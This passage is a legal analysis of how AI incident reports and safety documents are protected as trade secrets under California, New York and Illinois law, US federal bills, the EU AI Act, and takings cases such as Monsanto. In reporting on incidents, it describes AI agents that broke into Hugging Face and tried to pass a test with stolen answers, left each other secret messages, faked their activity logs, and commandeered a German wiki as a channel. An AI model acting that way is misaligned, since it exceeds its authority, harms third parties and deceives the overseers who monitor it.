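California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and fully exempts incident reports from public records requests. A developer can therefore keep a report from the public without choosing the right recipient or proving that anything in it is a trade secret. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on January 1, 2027. Under all three laws, trade secret claims matter mostly for the safety policies and model reports that developers must publish.

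### What developers may redact in California

Most of the duty to publish falls on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires them to post a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks and identify and respond to critical safety incidents. With each new model, they must also publish a report that summarizes their assessments of its catastrophic risks.

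Under subdivision (f), a developer may make redactions "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as it can without defeating the redaction's purpose, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

Suppose the developer in the earlier example, whose software checks one in every twenty agent sessions, includes that figure in its framework. It could black out the figure and note that it removed its monitoring rate so that competitors cannot copy its methods. Readers would know what kind of fact is missing and could judge whether the reason is plausible. Someone requesting records under FOIA may have to sue to get an explanation that specific.

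The developer might not be entitled to this redaction, though. Subdivision (f) mentions trade secrets but not the wider category of confidential commercial information, and the figure alone probably wouldn't qualify as a trade secret. The developer would have a stronger case citing cybersecurity, since an attacker could make use of knowing that 19 out of 20 sessions go unchecked.

Section 22757.12 does not require anyone to approve redactions in advance or give readers a way to challenge them. The main restraint is the risk that the state Attorney General will enforce the law, which carries fines of up to $1 million per violation. In an investigation, the Attorney General's staff could compare the published version with the unredacted text. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably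 and in good faith. Inventing a reason for a redaction might therefore itself be a violation.

Developers may also hold other companies' secrets. Martinez (2025) points out that they often license proprietary information under nondisclosure agreements, and that the right to redact applies only to published documents. The redaction clause protects "the frontier developer's trade secrets", so it may not cover a supplier's. This is a problem for a detailed framework, but it should rarely arise with an incident report, because California requires so little information that the developer can usually leave the supplier's out.

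By allowing redactions, the Legislature probably also made SB 53 less vulnerable to a lawsuit like xAI's challenge to California's training data law.

### Why incident reports need no trade secret claim

Section 22757.13(f) makes incident reports "exempt from the California Public Records Act", along with whistleblowers' reports and the summaries that large developers send the state about risks from using their own models internally. Cal OES also accepts incident reports from the public through the same portal developers use, and the exemption appears to cover those too. A researcher who reports an incident can still publish a copy of the report.

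The exemption is much stronger than FOIA's Exemption 4 because it covers whole documents and does not require Cal OES to foresee any harm from disclosure. A journalist who sued for a report could argue about little except whether the document was a report of a critical safety incident.

Section 22757.13 lets officials pass a report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" trade secret and security risks, but they can share a report containing trade secrets without the developer's consent, and the section does not require them to warn the developer first. The section does not list the public as a recipient, but it does not expressly forbid publication either, so it is unclear whether officials could legally publish a report.

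A developer could lose California's protection from public disclosure by reporting to the federal government instead. Cal OES may designate a federal law or guidance document with requirements at least as strict as California's, and developers may then follow that instead of SB 53's reporting rules. But the state exemption covers reports submitted to Cal OES. A developer that reported to a federal agency instead would have to rely on FOIA's exemptions, and the protection those provide varies by agency.

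### What the annual summaries must leave out

Cal OES's first anonymized annual summary is due on January 1, 2027, according to *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the State of California's list of reports that agencies owe the Legislature. The entry has a space for a link to each report, so the public will probably be able to read the summaries, even though SB 53 does not require them to be public.

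Cal OES must leave out of its report anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, and anything that another law bars it from including. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the Attorney General must follow the same rules in a separate annual report on complaints from whistleblowing employees, and must also protect their confidentiality.

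Officials have to recognize trade secrets to apply the rule on them. Developers have had little reason to mark any in their incident reports, because the whole report is exempt from public disclosure. SB 53 does not set up a process for officials to ask developers which parts are trade secrets, so a cautious official may leave out more than the law requires.

Anonymity will also be hard to achieve if Cal OES has reviewed only one or two incidents, because readers may be able to match even a brief summary with news stories. Cal OES could still safely publish some useful numbers, such as how many incidents of each kind developers reported, how many involved internal use of a model, and how long developers took to report them. A competitor probably couldn't profit from any of these.

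A summary with no incidents could mean either that nothing serious enough to report happened or that developers did not report what they should have. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee on privacy and consumer protection, said at a hearing in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

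### An incident below California's threshold

The hearing was about OpenAI's disclosure in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told lawmakers that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report. His agency later told Mission Local that lawmakers did not mean SB 53 to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies.

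SB 53 has four categories of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs), or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
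- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior.

Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so only the last category could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, thought the break-in might meet parts of this definition. The test was designed to measure hacking ability, not to provoke deception, and the agents had arguably deceived OpenAI by trying to pass with stolen answers. But they thought it was much harder to show that an incident with limited financial damage demonstrated an increased risk of catastrophe.

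The evidence of deception became stronger after Snow's testimony. In late August, outside investigators published a report on the break-in, and Mission Local writes that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. That looks like an attempt to defeat monitoring, but it does not settle whether the incident demonstrated a greater catastrophic risk. A developer would have to judge that within 15 days, often before anyone has investigated properly.

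Because no report was due, California's confidentiality rules did not affect what the public learned about the break-in. That depended on what OpenAI chose to disclose and on the terms it set for the investigators, who agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards were. KQED notes that California law makes hacked companies disclose data breaches, but AI developers face no equivalent requirement. Other laws may require some disclosure. Merken and Scarcella (2026) report in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. But a developer may have no clear duty to disclose alarming behavior in a test if the behavior harms nobody and is not material to investors.

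The exemption covers reports of critical safety incidents, so it may not protect developers that report less serious incidents out of caution. If Cal OES considers an incident less serious, a journalist could argue that the report is an ordinary public record, and the developer would need another exemption in the Public Records Act. The Legislature could remove this uncertainty by expressly protecting voluntary reports, but that would also keep more reports secret.

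The confidentiality rules will matter much more if California lowers its threshold. OpenAI has asked the state to toughen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Arnold and Llerena also want developers to report more incidents in more detail, with clear confidentiality rules, and want governments to be able to inform the public where appropriate. A brief notice filed while a developer is still dealing with an incident is easier to justify exempting from disclosure than a full account from months later. If lawmakers ask for both, they could exempt the first notice entirely and require developers to justify any redactions in the later account, as SB 53 already does for safety frameworks.

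### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act's redaction clause, in the New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, is almost identical to California's. But New York requires developers to describe their safety practices "in detail" and California does not, so developers may want to redact more in New York.

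Under section 1422 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The definition of such an incident is the same as California's, and the report is also exempt from public records requests.

New York's office will have more freedom to share reports than California officials do. It may send them to any other government body, and it "may consider" trade secret risks but does not have to. Copies it sends remain exempt from disclosure under New York's records law, although a federal agency would still have to apply FOIA to its own copy. The office may also share developers' summaries of risks from internal use, which California's law does not list among the documents its officials may share.

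New York's exemption for those summaries appears to cite the wrong section by mistake. It refers to summaries under section 1421, but section 1422 requires developers to submit them. A court would probably apply the exemption anyway, because the law elsewhere requires the office to let developers submit the summaries "confidentially."

The office will also be able to make rules, which could eventually give the public more information than it gets in California. Section 1429 lets the office consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", including for information after a critical safety incident. For example, it could require a developer to publish a short account once it has fixed the problem. If the office instead asked for a private follow-up report, the developer could not be sure of keeping it secret, because the exemption covers reports submitted under section 1422 and might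 not cover the follow-up.

New York's first annual summary is due in 2028. The office must leave out trade secrets and the other types of information that California excludes, but it may recommend changes to the law and add anything else it considers relevant to safety.

### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on July 6, 2026, according to the Springfield Business Journal. The law requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. Section 15 exempts the reports from the state's Freedom of Information Act. As in California, officials must strongly consider trade secret risks before sharing a report. They must also leave trade secrets out of an annual summary, first due by January 1, 2029.

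Section 10 gives developers the same right to redact published documents, but unlike the California and New York laws, it requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 and to let the auditor see the unredacted versions. To protect trade secrets and confidential business information, developers may make auditors read documents on site or restrict notes and copies. The audit covers compliance with all of section 10, including the rule that redactions must be necessary, so an auditor could report that a developer had blacked out passages that were not trade secrets.

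The developer then publishes the audit report with its own redactions. State officials may also ask for the report, but section 10 entitles them only to a redacted version, so a developer may be able to keep a trade secret from the state as well as the public. Lawmakers seem to have expected officials to obtain some unredacted copies anyway, because section 15 exempts any such copies the state holds from public records requests.

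An earlier version of California's SB 53 would also have required audits from 2030, according to the legislative history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). That version would have exempted the auditor's summary from the Public Records Act, so the public might have learned little from it directly, but someone outside the company would have checked the developer's compliance.

### Bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act would create a federal system in which developers send incident reports to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill with four colleagues on July 23, 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026)).

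According to a summary by PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation, the July version would have the Under Secretary create a confidential channel for developers' reports of critical safety incidents. It would also exempt assessment reports and their supporting materials from FOIA. Developers could keep sensitive material confidential but would have to give the regulator unredacted copies, which is clearer than the Illinois rule on audit reports.

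A confidential reporting channel does not by itself exempt a report from FOIA, although the promise of confidentiality would help a developer argue for withholding it under Exemption 4. The agency would probably still have to show that each withheld passage was commercial and that releasing it would cause harm. Congress could remove these requirements by extending the exemption for assessment reports to incident reports.

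| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Published safety documents | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Developers may redact trade secrets but must explain why | Exempt from public records requests |
| New York, RAISE Act | In force from January 1, 2027 | Same as California | Exempt, but the regulator may add publication requirements |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | In force from January 1, 2027, with safety frameworks due from 2028 | Same as California, but auditors see the full text | Exempt from public records requests |
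| FRONTIER Act, July version | Not law, and since revised | Developers could withhold sensitive material from the public but not from the regulator | Confidential channel to the Commerce Department |

The July version would also have overridden the incident reporting rules in all three states, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Developers would then have sent their mandatory reports to the federal government, which is subject to FOIA, and the state exemptions would have covered little. Trahan has since revised the bill. In early December, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reported that none of the three major proposals in Congress would override stronger state laws.

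Companies have also objected to sharing information with auditors and regulators. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have let developers redact trade secrets from published documents (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*). Industry critics still argued that its audits and data-sharing requirements could put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. An auditor could leak a secret or be hacked. Rules like those in Illinois address this risk by letting developers control how auditors handle documents, without hiding the information from everyone outside the company.

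Representative Moran has proposed a narrower U.S. House bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act*, which would require certain developers to send reports to the Secretary of Commerce. Moran's office says the bill protects "sensitive, classified, and security-relevant information" and allows agencies to share reports with intelligence and law enforcement officials. Because that description emphasizes security, a company might find it easier to protect the details of a software flaw than the number of customers affected.

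The other two major proposals could give federal officials access to far more than incident reports. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before the release of an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. FOIA would apply to the records agencies obtained or created under either proposal, unless Congress provided otherwise. Exemption 4 might not cover what evaluators observed directly. Developers that want certainty will probably ask Congress for a clause that cites Exemption 3 and covers both their own reports and the evaluators' notes.

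## How does EU law treat trade secrets in serious incident reports?

In the EU, a developer generally cannot withhold information from the authorities by claiming it is a trade secret, but the authorities must protect the secret once they have it. A journalist can still ask for the report, and before refusing, the European Commission may have to weigh the company's commercial interests against the public's interest in reading it.

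### Who has to report

The AI Act has two separate duties to report serious incidents. A "serious incident" is an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

| | Article 73 | Article 55 |
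|---|---|---|
| Covers | High-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants | General-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most powerful ones |
| Who receives the report | The national authority where the incident occurred, or in some cases the AI Office | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 10 for a death and two for disrupted infrastructure | "Without undue delay" |
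| Start date | August 2, 2026, but the high-risk rules start later | August 2, 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It receives a report about a high-risk system if it is also responsible for supervising that system, according to the European Commission's *Article 73*, an online edition of the amended law.

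Amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026 gave companies more time to comply with the high-risk rules (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Those rules now start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendments also postponed the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, but not Article 73 (ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*). Until the classification rules apply, a provider could argue that it has no high-risk system to report on.

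Article 55 of the AI Act, which already applies, requires providers to report "relevant information about serious incidents" and possible corrective measures (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*). The EU's voluntary code lists what to report, including the root cause and any failed safeguards. It gives signatories five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission published a template for the reports in November 2025 (MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025)). The code does not require anyone to publish the reports.

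The AI Act does not mention near misses, but signatories also have to consider them when they reassess their models' risks, as Hennis (2026) notes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. Records of near misses usually stay with the company, so a journalist generally cannot get them from the Commission.

### What officials can demand and must protect

Under Article 78 of the AI Act, the Commission, national authorities, the organizations that certify AI products, and anyone else involved in applying the Act must protect intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, "including source code" (RGPD's *Article 78 Confidentiality*). They must also protect investigations, legal proceedings and security interests. Article 55 applies these rules to everything that providers of general-purpose models submit under it.

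Officials can still exchange information and issue warnings, and companies must still provide information that criminal law requires. Article 78 also lets the Commission and EU countries share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. Warnings are probably the most useful of these exceptions for preventing another incident. If an agent broke in through a flaw in widely used software, officials could warn other companies about the flaw without releasing the developer's report.

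Article 78 lets officials request only data that is "strictly necessary". In a critique of the article, Oxford Law Blogs (2025) misread this phrase as a limit on what regulators may disclose. It also argued that a company often needs only to assert that something is confidential. This is a reasonable worry, because Article 78 has no procedure like NHTSA's for making companies substantiate their claims.

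The Act restricts access to source code most strictly. For high-risk systems, national authorities can get full access to documentation and training data when they need it for their work. They can get source code only if they need it to check whether the system complies with the Act, and only after tests and other checks have failed to show this (European Commission's *Article 74*).

The AI Office can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, and providers that supply incomplete or misleading information risk a fine, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Under Article 92, the Commission can also request access to source code when it evaluates a model.

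### The EU's definition of a trade secret

One of the exceptions in Article 78 relies on Directive 2016/943, the EU's trade secrets law. The directive defines a trade secret with much the same three tests as US law. The information must not be generally known among people who normally deal with that kind of information, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

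Under Article 5 of the directive, a court must dismiss a company's claim against someone who disclosed a trade secret to exercise freedom of expression, including freedom of the press, or to reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. A journalist who published a leaked incident report could rely on Article 5, and so could an employee who leaked it to expose a cover-up. Article 78 makes an exception for the same cases, but it is unclear whether this lets officials release a report on their own initiative.

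Under Article 1, the Trade Secrets Directive does not affect laws that require or allow public bodies to disclose information they received from companies. A developer therefore cannot use the directive to block a disclosure that the EU's public access law requires.

### Asking the Commission for a report

Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's rough equivalent of FOIA, gives EU citizens and residents a right to access documents held by the Commission, including those that companies sent it. Because the AI Office is part of the Commission, this right extends to incident reports sent to the AI Office.

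A journalist does not have to give a reason for the request. The Commission has 15 working days to answer and can take another 15 in exceptional cases. It must consult the developer first unless the answer is clear, but the developer has no veto. If the Commission refuses, the journalist can ask it to reconsider, and then sue in the EU's General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman.

The Commission must refuse access to a document if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests, "unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure." If an exception covers only part of the document, the Commission must release the rest.

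Suppose the report contains the one-in-twenty monitoring rate from the earlier example. The Commission would first ask whether releasing the rate would harm the developer's business. If it would, the journalist could argue that the public interest outweighs the harm. EU courts expect reasons specific to the case, so a general appeal to transparency is usually not enough. The journalist might point out that businesses are still using the same agent without knowing that nobody checks 95% of its sessions. This is a good argument, but requesters have rarely won on public-interest grounds.

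The developer might do better by citing public security, because the regulation has a separate exception for it that the public interest in disclosure cannot override. If the Commission reasonably concluded that releasing the figure would help attackers enough to endanger public security, it would have to withhold the figure, however useful it was to customers.

### The medicines cases

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled on companies' claims about safety data in two judgments on January 22, 2020. In both cases, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) had decided to release a company's reports with some redactions, and the company had sued to stop the release.

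*PTC Therapeutics v EMA* concerned a clinical study of Translarna, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The EMA had blacked out details such as batch numbers and laboratory equipment, but PTC wanted to keep the whole study report secret. *MSD Animal Health v EMA* concerned toxicology studies of Bravecto, a flea and tick treatment for dogs.

The companies argued that the agency should have presumed that such reports were entirely confidential, partly because a rival could use them as a guide for its own application. Advocate General Gerard Hogan, who advised the Court, agreed that a presumption should apply. The Court disagreed and held that an agency may sometimes presume that a type of document is confidential, but never has to, and can examine the document itself instead.

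Before the agency decides, a company that objects to disclosure must explain to it how releasing particular passages would "specifically and actually" harm the company's interests. The risk must be reasonably foreseeable and not purely hypothetical. PTC Therapeutics lost its case against the European Medicines Agency because it had claimed confidentiality for a whole report without giving the agency that explanation.

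Under these rulings, a developer would have difficulty relying on a letter to the AI Office as general as Tesla's to NHTSA. It would have to identify specific passages, such as the paragraph on how its monitor detects intrusions, and explain what a rival could do with them. It would struggle to do this for a sentence naming the company the agent broke into.

However, the EMA wanted to release the data, so the rulings are less helpful to a journalist when the Commission wants to withhold a report. In some areas, such as merger and state aid investigations, EU courts have let the Commission presume that whole files are confidential. The Commission could ask for the same presumption for AI incident files, and EU courts do not seem to have ruled on this yet.

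### Reports held by national authorities

Regulation 1049/2001 applies only to EU institutions. When a provider reports an incident to a national authority under Article 73, that country's access law governs the authority's copy. Germany's federal law allows authorities to release business secrets only with the company's consent, while Ireland's requires them to weigh the public interest, so the same report could be easier to obtain in Ireland.

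The journalist may also be able to request documents from the Commission, because national authorities must immediately notify it of any serious incident. Whatever they send it falls under the EU regulation on public access to documents. A member state can object to the release of a document it wrote, but it has to base the objection on one of the regulation's exceptions.

### OpenAI's notification

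OpenAI reported to the AI Office that its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. By early December, nobody seemed to have published the report or announced a request for it.

Lawyers and policy analysts disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider it reportable in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that it probably was not, because the Act exempts testing before a model's release and Article 55 applies to models on the market. But one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe (European DIGITAL SME Alliance, *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*). The exemption also does not cover real-world testing, and MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how that limit applies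 to a model that escapes from a closed test.

The dispute matters little for access to this report, since Regulation 1049/2001 covers documents the Commission holds whether or not the company had to submit them. It matters more for future incidents, because companies may not report them unless required to, which would leave journalists with no report to request.

The public cannot always tell whether a report exists. After OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages, TNW wrote in September that the Commission had confirmed receiving a report about the incident but would not say when OpenAI sent it. Later that month, however, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Euractiv also quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying that OpenAI had sent no formal report about another episode, in which independent researchers said its agents had targeted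 the software registry RubyGems. A journalist could ask for the arrival dates of OpenAI's reports alone. OpenAI could hardly call those dates a trade secret, and they would help show whether it had reported without undue delay.

The Commission could now also argue that releasing the full Hugging Face report would undermine an investigation. In October, the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The AI Office had asked both companies for more information because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The exception for investigations also gives way to an overriding public interest.

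Regulation 1049/2001 explicitly requires the Commission to weigh the public's need for the information when it withholds a report to protect commercial interests, though in practice the journalist requesting the report has to supply the reasons for disclosure. Under *Argus Leader*, a US agency applying Exemption 4 does not have to weigh that need, so a journalist could not use it to argue against a business secrecy claim there.

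## Can a government publish trade secrets it required a developer to submit?

A federal or state agency can usually publish a trade secret that a company had to submit, as long as the law allowed publication when the company submitted it. If the law guaranteed secrecy, the government may have to pay the company for publishing the secret. These rules come from the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. The clause also binds the states. California exempts incident reports from public records requests, so the question would arise there only if lawmakers decided to make the reports public.

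The main precedent is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1984.

### Monsanto's pesticide data

Monsanto, a chemical company, had to register its pesticides with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it could sell them. It had spent more than $23.6 million on the research in its applications, which covered how the pesticides affected people and the environment. Monsanto also used this data to develop new products, and kept it under tight security because competitors could have done the same.

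In 1978 Congress let the EPA disclose health, safety and environmental data about pesticides to the public, even if the data contained trade secrets. Manufacturing processes and some details about inert ingredients stayed secret unless disclosure was necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk. The EPA could also use one company's data when considering a rival's application. For data on new active ingredients, it needed the first company's permission during the first 10 years. For most other data, the rival had to offer to pay the first company during the first 15 years. Monsanto sued, and the trial judge barred the EPA from enforcing these provisions.

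The Supreme Court first had to decide whether the data was property. Justice Blackmun wrote that property rights come from sources such as state law, and that Missouri recognized trade secrets as property. An owner can sell a trade secret or put it in a trust, and a bankrupt company's secrets pass to the trustee who manages its assets. The Court therefore held that the Takings Clause protects trade secrets. The EPA argued that the federal pesticide law overrode Missouri's property law. The Court replied that if Congress could avoid paying in this way, the clause would have "lost all vitality."

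A law can reduce the value of property without taking it. To decide whether a law takes property, courts usually weigh three factors from a 1978 case, *Penn Central*: the economic impact on the owner, the character of the government's action, and whether the action interferes with "reasonable investment-backed expectations." The owner needs a good reason, such as a promise in a statute, to believe that the government will leave its property alone, rather than just a hope that it will.

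In *Monsanto*, the Court found this third factor so important that it did not need the other two. Monsanto's reasonable expectations depended on the law in force when it submitted each piece of data, and Congress had changed that law twice.

### The three periods

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the pesticide law provided | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | Nothing about disclosing health and safety data | No |
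| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | The EPA could not disclose trade secrets | Yes |
| After September 30, 1978 | The EPA could disclose most health, safety and environmental data | No |

When Monsanto submitted data after September 1978, it knew that the EPA might disclose it. The Court said the company could "hardly argue" that the EPA upset its expectations by doing what the law already allowed. Monsanto objected that the law made it give up property in exchange for permission to sell its products. The Court answered that pesticides had long been a source of public concern, and that a company could choose to sell only abroad if it valued its secrets more than the American market. But the company must know the terms when it submits the data, and the terms must be rationally related to a legitimate government interest.

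Between 1972 and 1978, companies could mark data they submitted to the EPA as trade secrets, and the law prohibited the agency from disclosing anything that both it and the company considered secret. This explicit guarantee gave Monsanto a good reason to expect secrecy. Disclosing the data would destroy Monsanto's property, because a trade secret is property only while its owner can keep others from using it.

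The Court's treatment of data from before 1972 is harder to defend. The Trade Secrets Act already made it a crime for federal officials to disclose such data without legal authority. The Court held that the Act did not guarantee confidentiality, because the government might later decide that disclosure was in the public interest. Justice O'Connor dissented on this point. She noted that the government's policy until 1970 had been to keep the data confidential, and she saw no reason why a promise in the pesticide law should count for more than a criminal statute. Courts nevertheless follow the majority's rule.

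### Why the remedy is compensation

Monsanto could not stop the EPA from disclosing even the data it had submitted under a promise of secrecy. The Constitution lets the government take property for public use if it pays, and the payment can come later. The Court accepted that disclosure was a public use, partly because it lets people check the EPA's decisions and judge a pesticide's risks for themselves. Monsanto could seek compensation under the Tucker Act, which lets owners sue the United States for money on constitutional claims. Because Monsanto had that remedy, the trial judge should not have blocked the law.

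The Tucker Act does not cover claims against states. A developer challenging a state law might therefore have a better argument for an injunction, but only if it had no other way to get compensation.

Compensation would cover only the competitive advantage a company loses when its secrets are disclosed. The Court explained in a footnote that a trade secret's value lies in that advantage. If disclosure reveals a pesticide's harmful side effects and customers stop buying it, the government owes the company nothing for the lost sales, because they result from customers valuing the product less. An AI developer might lose far more from customers reading about an incident than from competitors copying its methods, but it could claim compensation only for losses from the copying.

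### One incident report under three laws

Suppose an AI agent breaks into another company's network. Investigators want to know why the developer's monitoring software missed the break-in, so the developer's report to the government includes the complete rules the software uses to flag suspicious behavior. Those rules are a trade secret. Two years later, the government decides to publish the whole report.

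If the reporting law did not address publication, *Monsanto* suggests that the developer has no takings claim. The developer could reply that the Court relied on the long history of pesticide regulation, whereas laws on frontier AI are very new. Hattingh, writing about training data summaries, argues that AI's newness counts against developers, because they had no established tradition of secrecy to rely on and should have expected regulation. That argument is stronger for summaries than for detection rules, which resemble technical secrets the law has long protected.

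Even if publication would not be a taking, officials may lack the authority to publish. The Trade Secrets Act still applies to federal employees, so Congress might have to authorize disclosure first, as it did for pesticide data in 1978.

If the law promised secrecy, the government could still publish the rules, but it would probably have to pay for the advantage the developer lost. The developer's claim would be much weaker if the law had told it to mark its trade secrets and it had not marked the rules. Even if the law promised to keep the entire report secret, the developer could not demand payment for details such as the date of the break-in, because *Monsanto* required both a promise of secrecy and data that was a trade secret under state law.

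A developer would have the weakest claim if the law announced in advance that the government would publish these reports and publication served a purpose such as preventing similar break-ins. But the company in *Monsanto* submitted its data to get a registration, and a developer gets nothing comparable for reporting an incident. To apply *Monsanto*, a court would probably have to treat the right to sell the product as the benefit. That reasoning works poorly when a law also covers models that a developer uses only internally, because the developer could not avoid the duty to report by staying out of the market.

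Lawmakers who might want to publish incident reports should therefore say so before developers submit any. For example, the law could say that the state will publish the date, the harm, the affected systems and the type of safeguard that failed, but will withhold source code and detection rules unless people need them to prevent serious harm. The 1978 pesticide law used a similar exception for manufacturing processes. Lawmakers should also avoid promising complete secrecy just to reassure developers, because publishing those reports later could be expensive.

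Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, suggests that if a company must submit information to get something like a license, the government can remain free to publish it by not promising secrecy. Explicitly announcing that it may publish the information is safer, because if the government says nothing, the developer can still argue that it expected secrecy.

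### Can a state demand secrets as the price of selling a product?

In *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for Massachusetts and several nearby states, struck down a Massachusetts law about cigarette ingredients even though companies had advance notice of possible disclosure.

A 1996 Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to list the added ingredients of each brand in order of amount. The state could publish a list if it had a reasonable scientific basis for concluding that this "could reduce risks to public health" and its attorney general advised that publication would not be an unconstitutional taking. The companies had spent millions of dollars developing their recipes. Some had tried and failed to work out their rivals' recipes by chemical analysis, but they argued that a published list would make the analysis much more useful,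 and the state did not dispute this.

The companies sued before they handed over any lists, whereas Monsanto was trying to protect data that the government already held. The timing mattered because, under *Monsanto*, a company that submits a secret knowing that the government may publish it has little ground to object afterward. A developer that objects to a law on publishing incident reports may likewise have to sue before it files a report.

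Two of the three judges ruled for the companies. Judge Torruella applied the three *Penn Central* factors. He found that the companies could lose an enormous amount of money and had some reasonable expectation of secrecy, because Massachusetts had long protected trade secrets. He was not convinced that publishing whole recipes would do much for public health, and thought the state should have to show more than that publication "could" help. He noted that Minnesota required companies to disclose only their use of certain harmful substances, while Texas collected complete lists but kept the trade secrets confidential.

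Torruella concluded that Massachusetts could not make the companies give up their secrets in exchange for the right to sell an ordinary legal product, even though they could have protected their recipes by leaving the state. Monsanto could similarly have sold its pesticides abroad, but he reasoned that it had received a valuable government benefit in return for its data, including a registration and a period of exclusive use for new ingredients. He considered the right to sell an ordinary legal product more like the right to build on one's own land, which the Supreme Court had refused to treat as a government benefit in 1987.

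Judge Selya agreed that the law unconstitutionally forced the companies to choose between their secrets and the Massachusetts market. But he thought Torruella had overcomplicated the case, because under *Monsanto* a reasonable expectation of secrecy was enough to decide it. Judge Lipez dissented. Compensation is the normal remedy, and the court upheld an injunction against the law only because Massachusetts had not objected to that remedy on appeal.

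An AI developer could argue that its models are also ordinary legal products. The argument would be strongest against a law that let a state publish complete detection rules whenever they might be useful. It would be weaker if the state published only the facts that explain a danger, which is close to the Minnesota approach that Torruella preferred. It would also be weaker if the state licensed frontier models, because the developer would then receive a benefit more like Monsanto's registration.

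### Raisins, farms and drug prices

The Supreme Court has not decided another case about taking trade secrets since *Monsanto*, but two of its later decisions on other kinds of property affect the argument.

In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government had told raisin growers to hand over 47% of their crop. It argued that, as in *Monsanto*, the growers received a benefit in return, because they could sell the rest. The Court rejected this argument, which supports Torruella's view that selling an ordinary product is not a government benefit. But the Court distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about companies that had to disclose the hazards of dangerous substances in order to sell them. A report on how an AI agent caused harm also describes a product's hazards. A developer could reply that software is not a hazardous substance, but this would be harder to argue just after its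 software had caused harm.

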